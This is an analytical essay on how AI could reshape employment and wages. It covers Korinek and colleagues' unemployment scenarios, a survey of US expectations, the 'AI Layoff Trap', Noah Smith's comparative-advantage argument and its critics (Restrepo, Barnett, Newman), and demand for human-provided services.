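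The difference between the two scenarios partly reflects how many jobs firms can cut without dismissing anyone. In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs for unemployment each month, and a firm can shrink at that pace just by not replacing them. Cognitive employment falls by about 0.1% a month in the substantial scenario, well below that rate. In the extreme scenario it falls by almost 0.6% a month on average, and faster toward the end, so firms have to lay people off. Fewer workers also quit when other jobs are scarce, which is when firms want to shrink fastest.

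The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's low unemployment doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. A recession unrelated to AI could obscure the early signs.

### Why electricians gain and analysts lose

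In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because AI makes the economy larger but does none of the non-cognitive work. In Anthropic's example, if AI speeds up designs and permits, more construction projects go ahead, which increases demand for builders.

The size of the raise depends on how scarce these workers become. Output is 32% higher than without AI, but the other occupations have only about 14% more workers, so the ratio of output to workers in those occupations is about 16% higher. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a 1% rise in the price of this work reduces demand for it by only about 0.5%. To bring demand down to what the available workers can do, wages have to rise by a factor of about 1.16 squared, or roughly 35%, which is close to the 33.6% in the table.

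Cognitive workers have the opposite problem. AI takes over nearly half of their former work, mostly without their help, and creates no new tasks for them. Many cannot leave these jobs quickly enough, and competition for the remaining ones pushes pay down. With 21.5% fewer jobs at 11.5% lower pay, the group earns 31% less in total than it would have without AI. The other group gains almost exactly as much, so workers as a whole earn about what they would have without AI, while capital owners earn 81% more.

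Automation can lower workers' pay or leave them unemployed, and the mix depends on how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages adjusting at different speeds.

| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment | Other wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | +70.1% |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% | +33.6% |
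| A quarter of the gap each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | +25.8% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +21.1% |

In the first row, almost everyone has a job, but cognitive workers have lost two-fifths of their pay. As with the handloom weavers, this damage would not show up in the employment figures. In the last row, cognitive workers who keep their jobs do fine, but a quarter of them have no work.

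Average wages also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as data centers. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and keep more of the gains. In the main version of the extreme scenario, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, and the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI. If the same rise increases supply by only 1%, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower. The researchers acknowledge that the 3% figure is generous by the standard of past saving over five years, but they argue that companies can finance computing capacity around the world and build it in a year or two.

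Workers can lose income even if AI is less powerful than in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues also combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's high automation, difficult job search and lack of new tasks, and assumed that capital was scarce. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

### What the scenarios leave out

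The model's most important omission for jobs is robotics. Everyone in the model who loses cognitive work can move into the other 38% of jobs, which AI never automates. Capable robots would take some of those jobs, so the model would then understate unemployment and greatly overstate how much electricians' pay rises. This is largely why the model stops at 2030.

The model also leaves out slumps in demand. No waiter in the model loses his job because a laid-off analyst stops eating out, so it may underestimate unemployment. But it also omits government responses and the extra demand from building data centers, both of which could keep more people in work.

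The model uses average wages, which hide individual losses. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's average wage, as if she had spent years in the trade. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10% to 20%, and those who changed occupation lost the most. The model therefore understates the harm to people who change occupations, even if its unemployment rate is right.

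The scenarios also leave out catastrophic risks from AI, which has no obvious effect on the unemployment figures but makes every scenario look safer than it would be.

Two simplifications in the model probably exaggerate unemployment. The first is that new workers join each group in proportion to its current size, although a school leaver who sees office jobs vanishing might train as a plumber instead. The second is that nobody gives up looking for work because of AI. If some displaced workers retired early, the unemployment rate would be lower, though no more people would have jobs.

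Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations and attach no probabilities to them, so the middle one is not a forecast or even a best guess. The publisher, Anthropic, is an AI developer with an interest in how people see its technology. AI raises GDP in all three scenarios, largely because they assume it makes work cheaper. But the results for office workers don't make AI look good, and readers can check the equations or try their own assumptions in an online version. Anthropic also lists objections from outside economists. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

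### What Americans expect

For the same project, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI in August 2026. Respondents said when they expected AI to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

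Of those surveyed, 52% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suited it, but 49% thought it at least halved the time.

The median answers were that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks, people would use it for 40% of what it could do, and about half of that use would replace workers. A displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search today. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all the necessary questions about 2030. In the median results, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment was 4.6%, almost the same as in the substantial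 scenario.

The 4.6% unemployment figure is not the typical American's prediction, because survey respondents were not asked for one. The match also arises partly because the researchers took wage rigidity, the supply of capital and the creation of new tasks from the substantial scenario. The public has underestimated AI progress before, so its expectations are weak evidence about the actual pace.

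People may also be underestimating the risk to their own jobs. Judging by the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but the same group's median answer for their own working hours was 27%. Workers who expect AI to do mainly other people's jobs have little reason to start retraining early, and a late start would slow the adjustment.

### The layoff trap

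"The AI Layoff Trap", a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models a fall in spending, which the scenarios leave out. It implies that competing firms can automate more than is good even for their owners, because each firm that replaces workers also reduces spending at its rivals. Scott Santens disputes some of the paper's conclusions in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, but accepts this point.

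Suppose an industry has ten identical firms. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. The firm that automated it loses a tenth of that, $3.50, and its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

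Firms also have to fit AI into their work. Suppose this costs nothing for the easiest task and rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until the cost reaches $66.50, which is its saving minus its own lost sales, so it automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in sales lost across all of them and stop at 35%. Their profits would be higher, and more workers would keep their wages.

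The trap is worse if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $80 per task and is easy to install, a firm that automates a task saves $20 and loses $3.50 in sales, so it automates. When all ten firms do this, each automated task saves $20 but costs the industry $35 in sales. An agreement to limit automation would not last, because any firm could gain by breaking it. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, which is $31.50 in this example.

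The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on what happens to the money the firms save. If their owners spend it on new kitchens or data centers, other industries gain the sales that this one lost. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners save more of any extra income than workers do, and that a maker of cheap furniture can't quickly switch to selling yachts. If competition forces prices down instead, customers can buy more with the same income. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their dollar-based measure of welfare understates this benefit.

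Extra saving doesn't necessarily reduce total spending either. It normally pushes interest rates down, which encourages other people and firms to borrow and spend. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if this worked perfectly, the fall in demand would not justify their tax. They argue that it fails when interest rates are already close to zero, or when displaced workers can't borrow to get through a bad year. Banks are reluctant to lend to people without a job. But with prices rising 3.7% a year and companies spending heavily on data centers, the United States did not look short of demand in late 2026.

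The model's assumption that displaced workers recover only part of their income has good historical support, as past layoffs caused large and lasting losses of earnings. But if new jobs paid more than the old ones, the model would predict that firms automate too little. It also covers only a single period, so it cannot show how long the losses would last. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits in highly competitive industries during mass layoffs. AI has not yet caused layoffs on that scale, so nobody has been able to test this prediction.

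Santens objects mainly to how the model treats a universal basic income, as a fixed payment that cannot affect a firm's decision to automate. The finding that it doesn't slow automation follows from that definition. He argues that a guaranteed income would help people retrain or hold out for better jobs, which would raise the share of income they recover and weaken the trap. Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say the result does not apply to every kind of basic income.

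The trap is therefore more convincing as a danger of fast automation than as a general law. Displaced workers who find equally good jobs within weeks hardly cut their spending, but if they search for years, the lost sales can cause layoffs in jobs that AI cannot do. In the extreme scenario, electricians could lose much of their raise because unemployed analysts would spend less on home renovations.

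### When a temporary shock becomes permanent

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, high unemployment eventually passes. Once workers have moved and firms have added enough capital, everyone earns the same wage, which is typically higher than it would have been without AI. This is a reason for optimism about jobs, but it assumes the adjustment can finish.

AI may keep taking over new occupations indefinitely, which could keep unemployment high even if displaced workers always find new jobs. Suppose a typical worker loses her job to AI after every five years of work and then takes eight months, the survey's median estimate, to find another. She would spend about 12% of her working life unemployed, and an economy of such workers would have an unemployment rate of about 12% for as long as this pattern continued.

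A long enough shock can also make it harder for people to return to work. A programmer who has been unemployed for three years has outdated skills and fewer contacts. Employers may wonder why nobody else has hired him, and he may stop looking for a job.

Lower wages would help only if they stayed high enough to live on. If AI can do an analyst's work for the equivalent of $2 an hour, no employer will hire her to do it at the minimum wage, however long she waits. She needs a different kind of work, one that machines don't do more cheaply.

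In the model, other occupations always provide jobs that displaced workers can retrain for. If robots could also wire houses, cook meals and drive trucks at low cost, faster retraining would not solve the problem, because no large group of jobs would be protected from automation.

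## Paid work when AI is better at everything

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people might still earn a good living even if AI and robots eventually outperform them at everything, from tax law to plumbing. He published the argument in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026).

### Smith's argument

Smith starts with a textbook example. A venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary is worse at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in typing, since the secretary's time has no other use as valuable as the venture capitalist's dealmaking.

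For AI, the argument has five steps:

1. AI runs on compute, and at any moment the world has a limited amount of it. People don't need compute to work.
2. Using AI for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other thing the same compute could do.
3. AI is vastly better than people at some tasks and only somewhat better at others.
4. The owners of AI use it where it earns the most and leave other tasks to people.
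5. As AI makes society richer, demand for AI grows and its opportunity cost rises, so people can charge a lot for the tasks that AI is too valuable to do.

In Smith's illustration, one gigaflop (a unit of computing capacity) produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient.

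The repost makes clear that Smith considers good jobs possible however capable AI becomes, though many readers thought he was promising them. They would require a constraint on AI that does not apply to people, and he suggests either a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centers can use. A general shortage of energy would not be enough, because people need energy too. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, so his argument depends on human control but gives no reason to expect it.

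The first four steps show only that people would have something useful to do. Whether it would pay well depends on the fifth.

### A counselor and a chip

Suppose that in an hour a chip running AI can produce 100 data analyses or 10 counseling sessions, and a person can produce one analysis or one session.

| | Analyses per hour | Sessions per hour | Analyses given up for each session |
|---|---|---|---|
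| Chip | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person is worse than the chip at both jobs but gives up fewer analyses for each counseling session. If ten people counsel for an hour, they free a chip to produce 100 analyses in that time. Those ten people could have produced only 10 analyses, so this division of labor yields 90 more analyses and the same number of counseling sessions.

An hour of the person's counseling replaces six minutes of a chip's time, so clients who care only about the counseling will pay her at most a tenth of the price of a chip-hour. She can earn up to 20 cents an hour if a chip-hour sells for $2, and up to $100 if it sells for $1,000. If so many people offer counseling that AI does none of it, the price of a session can fall further, to as little as 2 cents when a chip-hour sells for $2. Below that, she would earn more by switching to analyses.

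Real chip rents are much closer to the cheap case. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour on one index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the counselor would earn at most 27 cents an hour. For her to earn $20, chip rents would have to rise more than seventyfold. But the example's productivity figures are invented. If replacing an hour of her work took ten chip-hours instead of a tenth of one, she could earn $27 an hour even at October's price. Her wage therefore depends on both the price of compute and the amount needed to replace her.

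A low dollar wage does not necessarily mean poverty. An hour of her work buys the same ten analyses whether she earns 20 cents or $100, because the price of an analysis rises and falls with the price of a chip-hour. But her wage does affect how much food, housing and electricity she can buy. If AI made these as cheap as analyses, she could live on very little money.

### What sets wages after AGI

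Restrepo models wages in a world with AGI and ever-growing compute, dividing work into bottleneck and supplementary work. For the economy to keep growing, either the amount or the price of bottleneck work must grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Growth can continue without any increase in supplementary work or a soaring price for it. Supplementary work may include the arts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics.

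Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not reserve any kind of bottleneck work for people. Suppose counseling were a bottleneck and only people did it. As compute grew, the economy would produce more and more analyses but no more counseling sessions, and the price of a session would rise until using chips for counseling became profitable. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. Similarly, when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative prices.

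If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually follows a simple formula:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Each worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace her, so she chooses the task that saves the most compute, which in the example is counseling.

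Suppose *A* is $1 and it would take 100 units of compute to replace all workers.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay is still limited by the cost of the compute that could replace the worker. If a judge cost more than that compute, courts would save money by automating her job. Restrepo argues that some supplementary work stays human because enough people already do it to keep its pay below the cost of automation. People in these jobs might carry on much as before, but they could not expect their wages to grow with the economy.

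Wages can grow if AI also does scientific research, since new technology raises the value of what each unit of compute and each hour of work produces. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and technology improves by only 10% a year because ideas become harder to find. In Restrepo's equations, wages then grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. This supports Smith's expectation of rising pay, but the labor share still tends toward zero.

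### If physical work stays hard to automate

Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that AI can do all bottleneck work with a finite amount of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes this assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room or folding a shirt, are much harder for computers than mathematics is.

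In Bara's model, a fixed fraction of income goes to physical work, whether people or machines do it. If some essential physical work always needs people, workers keep that fraction no matter how much compute there is. If machines can do the work but need an enormous amount of compute, workers keep their share only until that much is available. In his numerical example, physical work receives half of all income, and machines take it over after 92 years.

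That date is unreliable. The example appears to treat an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the total for a whole year, which understates the available compute by a factor of about 30 million. Correcting this shortens the wait to about six years. But the example also includes only half a million workers, and with 3.5 billion the wait would be roughly 50 years. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish whether any essential physical work will always need people.

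### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. For example, suppose 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could produce $50 million a year using only pre-AGI methods. In a competitive market, their wages equal what they add to output. If they earned only $40 million in the AGI economy, moving them to a "no-AGI zone" where they worked in the old way would therefore raise total output by $10 million. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so no such gain is possible and the group must earn at least $50 million.

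The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and electricity, it has to outbid data centers for them, and the argument no longer works. Restrepo replies that the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But the gains could go to the people who own the land and other resources, which would not compensate a tenant whose wage falls.

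The starting point also matters, because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in a world without automation. Suppose a worker would earn $20 an hour without automation, earns $50 today because machines have made her remaining tasks more valuable, and would earn $25 after AGI. The theorem holds because $25 is more than $20, but she would lose half her current pay. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's models is this kind of fall, from the high wages of partial automation. Thompson and colleagues, who raise this objection, cite research finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

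Even if total wages rise, individuals can lose a great deal. A surgeon might earn $300 an hour because only people with her training can operate. If developers suddenly produce a system that can do the same work using compute that costs $40 an hour, and chips are plentiful, hospitals can adopt it at once and her wage drops to $40. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition, because the arrival of new software determines when each task is automated. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI still can't do may earn unusually high wages until it can do those tasks too.

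Suppose the software arrives early but chips are so scarce that an hour of AI surgery costs $500. Hospitals keep the surgeon until the price falls to match her pay. After that, her wage falls gradually with the cost of compute, so she still loses in the end but gets some warning. Total wages rise steadily throughout this compute-binding transition.

Catalini and colleagues expect similar sudden losses among workers who are well paid because nobody can measure their output precisely enough to automate it. Once someone finds a way to measure it, their pay drops toward the cost of compute, so a high wage is poor evidence that a job is secure.

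### If compute keeps getting cheaper

Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He replies that no amount of abundance would matter, because a richer society would want more from AI and so drive up its opportunity cost "without limit".

Smith is right that compute has an opportunity cost as long as someone has a valuable use for more of it. But its price depends on the least valuable use it still goes to, not on the total value it creates. Water is essential to life but cheap, because there is enough left over to wash cars. In Smith's doctor example, the human keeps her patients because another gigaflop would be worth $2,000 in engineering. If chips became so plentiful that another gigaflop added only $50 there, its owner would do better to use it in medicine. Competition could then push the price of an AI appointment down to about $50, and a human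 appointment, which is worth a fifth as much, would bring in at most $10.

In Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute levels off as compute grows, so more compute alone neither makes human work worthless nor keeps raising its value. Growing demand could push wages up indefinitely only if technology kept making each unit of compute more productive.

The amount of compute needed to replace a person can fall. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI counseling became cheaper at the same rate, a counselor who could charge $100 an hour now could charge only about $7.70 a year later and 59 cents the year after. Restrepo assumes that every task requires some minimum amount of computation, so these savings eventually run out, but nobody knows how low that minimum is. The benchmarks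 also cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they are weak evidence of what automating counseling would cost.

For now, Smith's premise that compute is scarce is accurate. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent for an H100 rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026. The chip dates from 2022, so its rent would normally be falling, but customers who couldn't get newer chips were turning to it. The rise had partly reversed by mid-October, at least on EconoTimes' index. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, still well below the world's workforce of several billion people. With efficient open models, however, the same memory could run billions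 of agents.

Scarcity also attracts investment. Fortune (2026) describes the AI industry as spending roughly 2% of GDP a year on the premise that demand for compute is almost infinite. If the premise is right, chips may stay expensive for some time. But each new data center adds to the supply, and chips keep improving. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI.

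Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and chips made for parallel computing will eventually reach the same physical limits. But slower chip progress would protect wages only if software stopped improving too. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

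They also cite an estimate that people will stay cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks it can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. How long people stay cheaper depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If AI costs 1,000 times as much as a person, halving the cost each year closes the gap in ten years, but cutting it 13-fold each year does so in less than three. The price of answering benchmark questions leaves out the cost of fitting a system to a particular workplace, so the slower rate may be more accurate for many jobs.

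### Wages below subsistence

Comparative advantage guarantees that trade between people and AI can produce gains, but a person's wage could still be too low to cover food. The researcher Matthew Barnett makes this objection in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025).

Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labor. In the simplest version of his model, with land as the fixed resource, output is

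*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*

where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is human and AI labor together, *K* is other capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and technology stays the same.

| What grows a thousandfold | New wage as a share of the old one |
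|---|---|
| Labor only | 6% |
| Labor and capital | 50% |
| Labor, capital and land | 100% |

The first row describes a possible short-term danger, because it may be much easier to run more copies of an AI than to build railways and factories for them to use. The second row describes the long-term problem. Even if AI builds all the capital it needs, it cannot build more land, so each worker has less land to work with. In this example, technology would have to double for wages to recover.

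Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts it can do so forever, because productivity growing at even 1% a year would increase by a factor of about 10^129 over 30,000 years. As technology approached its physical limits, scarce land and energy would push wages down again. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages that fell below subsistence eventually recovered, because people died and labor became scarcer. If AI can do all the work, a fall in the human population no longer makes labor scarce. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may need less energy than a person for the same work.

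Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These numbers do not come from his model. A physical limit that might take thousands of years to reach is little evidence about the next 20, so the first guess must depend on capital or natural resources becoming scarce much sooner. How much they limit production is uncertain. Phil Trammell notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that doubling all labor and capital might slightly less than double output, because natural resources would not double with them, or slightly more than double it, because a larger economy has advantages of its own.

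The danger is greatest for goods that need scarce resources. At 20 cents an hour, the counselor earns $1.60 for an eight-hour day. She can eat if AI cuts the cost of a day's food to 50 cents, but not if demand for land from data centers and solar farms raises it to $5. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about rare earth minerals, which more labor or compute cannot readily produce. They add that some goods, such as the best house in town, are valuable because of rank, so AI cannot provide them to everyone.

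People would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages could collapse while most people became much better off, because they would have other income, for instance from investments. They also concede that comparative advantage alone would not support people. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in concluding that most people would be better off.

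### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of workers that technology made obsolete. The number of horses in the United States fell by about 85% between 1910 and 1960, as cars, trucks and tractors took over their work. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, says the comparison was one of the most common responses to his claim that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Critics argue that horses must also have had a comparative advantage in something, so the same could happen to people.

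Smith accepts that comparative advantage did not save the horses. He attributes their decline to competition for scarce resources, especially city land for stables and human time to look after them. Suppose a horse saved its owner $1 a day in engine time but cost $3 a day to keep. It would still have a comparative advantage in pulling carts, but its owner would be better off without it.

The same calculation could apply to a person whose work saves compute worth less than what she needs to live on. The horse analogy therefore refutes any claim that comparative advantage protects living standards. It is a weaker guide to what would happen to people, because employers owned their horses and could stop feeding them. People can own land and shares, and they can vote for governments that tax the owners of data centers. Smith relies on this difference when he says that most governments would probably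 stop AI from taking the energy people need to survive. This political prediction holds only while people have enough power to make governments act.

### When hiring someone costs more than it saves

A worker can also be too expensive to employ even at a wage of zero. The programmer Steve Newman gives three reasons why in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his 2024 response to Smith.

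People may waste valuable inputs. Suppose a human surgeon fails in 5 more operations per 100 than an AI surgeon, and each failure costs $100,000 in further treatment and harm to the patient. The human adds $5,000 to the expected cost of every operation. Even if she worked for free, a hospital would let her operate only if the AI's time was worth more than $5,000 per operation. Human delivery drivers would add costs in the same way if they had more accidents than AI drivers.

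Dealing with people also takes time. Someone has to find the worker, agree on a price, explain the job and check the result. In the counseling example, an hour of a person's work saves six minutes of chip time. If an AI needs seven minutes of chip time to brief her and review her notes, hiring her saves nothing. The simple model of comparative advantage leaves this time out. It hardly matters when a manager hires a secretary, but it matters more as AI becomes faster and cheaper.

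Finally, the tasks in which people have a comparative advantage may change too fast for them to keep up. Smith shares this worry and gives the example of AI taking over medicine, then becoming so valuable elsewhere ten years later that hospitals want human doctors again. By then, medical schools would have declined.

A commenter on Newman's essay defends Smith by arguing that AI would be too expensive for ordinary jobs, because its owners would have to pull it away from research on fusion or disease. This is a good answer if another hour of compute is worth thousands of dollars in research, but it fails if there are enough chips left over to drive vans once researchers have all they can use.

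### Limiting data centers

In March 2024, Newman emailed Smith about what he saw as the central problem. If AI is so productive, why wouldn't its owners put every resource into building more of it, including the land and energy that keep people alive? Smith's essay had cited Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a reason to expect compute to stay scarce. Newman pointed out that companies could still build more factories, using an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed.

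By the end of *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange that Newman published, he and Smith agreed on more than their essays suggested. If something naturally limits the amount of AI, people should have plenty of work. A law limiting the energy that data centers use could have the same effect. Governments could also nationalize natural resources and share out the proceeds, in which case people might not need jobs. Without any of these, a potentially large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit on AI.

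In his 2026 repost, Smith puts more weight on legal limits. He says the real economic danger is that AI will use up land and energy that people need. He favors laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centers that US senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

An energy limit would protect living standards better than it would protect wages. It would leave more electricity and farmland for households, which would help keep food affordable. But the same electricity can run more AI as software and chips improve. If AI counseling came to need a tenth as much compute, a data center with a fixed power supply could replace ten times as many counselors, and each counselor's hour would save only a tenth as much compute. A counselor's wage would then fall unless the price of compute rose tenfold or regulators tightened the limit. Each tightening would make AI services more expensive and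 give data center owners more reason to fight the law.

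## Demand for work because a person does it

Cheaper AI counseling lowers a human counselor's pay only if her clients see the two as interchangeable. Some clients may want a person to listen to them, and a machine that gave identical answers would not satisfy them. *What will remain for people to do* calls this a "preference limit" on automation. It separately discusses limits from comparative advantage and moral limits, which concern tasks that might require human moral judgment.

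Customers must prefer a human worker strongly enough to pay the difference in price. Suppose a barber's haircut costs $30 and an identical one from a robot costs $5. The barber keeps only the customers who would pay at least $25 extra to have a person do it.

This argument doesn't require AI to be bad at anything, so it could hold even after AGI in the wide sense arrives. It supports optimism about jobs, but not about human control.

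### Which jobs pass the test

Many people have jobs that their customers would give to a machine if they could. A homeowner hires a plumber because no robot can fix the pipe yet. A patient who distrusts an AI's diagnosis may want only the more accurate opinion, and he will change his mind once AI has a good enough record. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight reasons people might still have work after AGI, and four are temporary barriers of this kind. Machines take time to build and install, they have to learn things nobody has written down, customers are slow to trust them, and laws reserve some jobs for people.

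Korinek's other four reasons have more to do with human nature: authentic connection, the identity of athletes and performers, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI is aligned with human values.

Sport and live performance are the clearest examples of work that is in demand because a person does it. Computers play chess far better than any person, yet people spend more to watch human players. Korinek doubts that soccer fans would be as impressed by robots that beat a human team, or ballet fans by a robot that outperformed a prima ballerina. Religious roles are another example where believers hold that only someone with a soul can perform a rite.

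Therapy, child care and teaching are harder to classify. Parents may want someone who really cares about their child, but they also want the child to be safe and to learn to read. Korinek expects that as AI improves, people who insist on a human will have to give up more quality, so fewer may insist. For goods, the buyer of a hand-stitched suit may value the tailor's involvement, but most people buying socks do not care whether a person made them.

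Judges are a different case because the parties to a lawsuit do not choose their judge. Human judges keep their jobs because the law requires judges to be human. Citizens may want that rule for good moral reasons, but it lasts only as long as they can make legislators keep it.

Korinek expects most of these niches to shrink eventually, including the ones rooted in human nature.

### Imas's relational sector

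Alex Imas of Google DeepMind is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. To critics who say that not everyone is creative, he replies that "you don't need to be Picasso." He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, hospitality workers and many local services in the sector, as well as artists.

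A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. In a conversation with Trammell on Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas gave the example of a doctor. AI could handle the insurance forms, the calls to drug companies and the diagnosis, but patients might still pay more to have a person deliver the news and support them.

Imas's main argument is that when AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people have money left over and spend more of it on the things they want more of as they get richer. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

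He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The example suggests that customers valued the baristas, but it is hard to tell how much, because the company also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

Imas expects the labor share to fall but to remain substantial.

### New things to buy

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, agrees that a mild preference for human services could in principle keep the labor share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, measures a consumer's satisfaction as

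*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. However much the consumer buys, machine-made goods provide at most *N* units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Suppose *N* starts at 10 and *L* stays at 1, because the supply of people doesn't grow. Spending on each kind of good is proportional to its quantity times the extra satisfaction from one more unit, so labor's share of spending is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + *K*e^(−*K*/*N*)).

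| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labor's share if *N* stays at 10 | Labor's share if *N* grows in step with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is almost worthless to them, and they spend nearly everything on human services. In the last column, inventors keep creating new goods that people want, so this never happens.

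Trammell considers the last column more realistic. People have kept inventing new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware of these, could have predicted that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

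New goods also compete for people's time. Someone who prefers a self-driving taxi will not ride with a human driver even if the ride is free, because she can take only one ride at a time. If AI entertainment became extraordinarily good, spending an evening at the theater would mean giving up an evening of something better.

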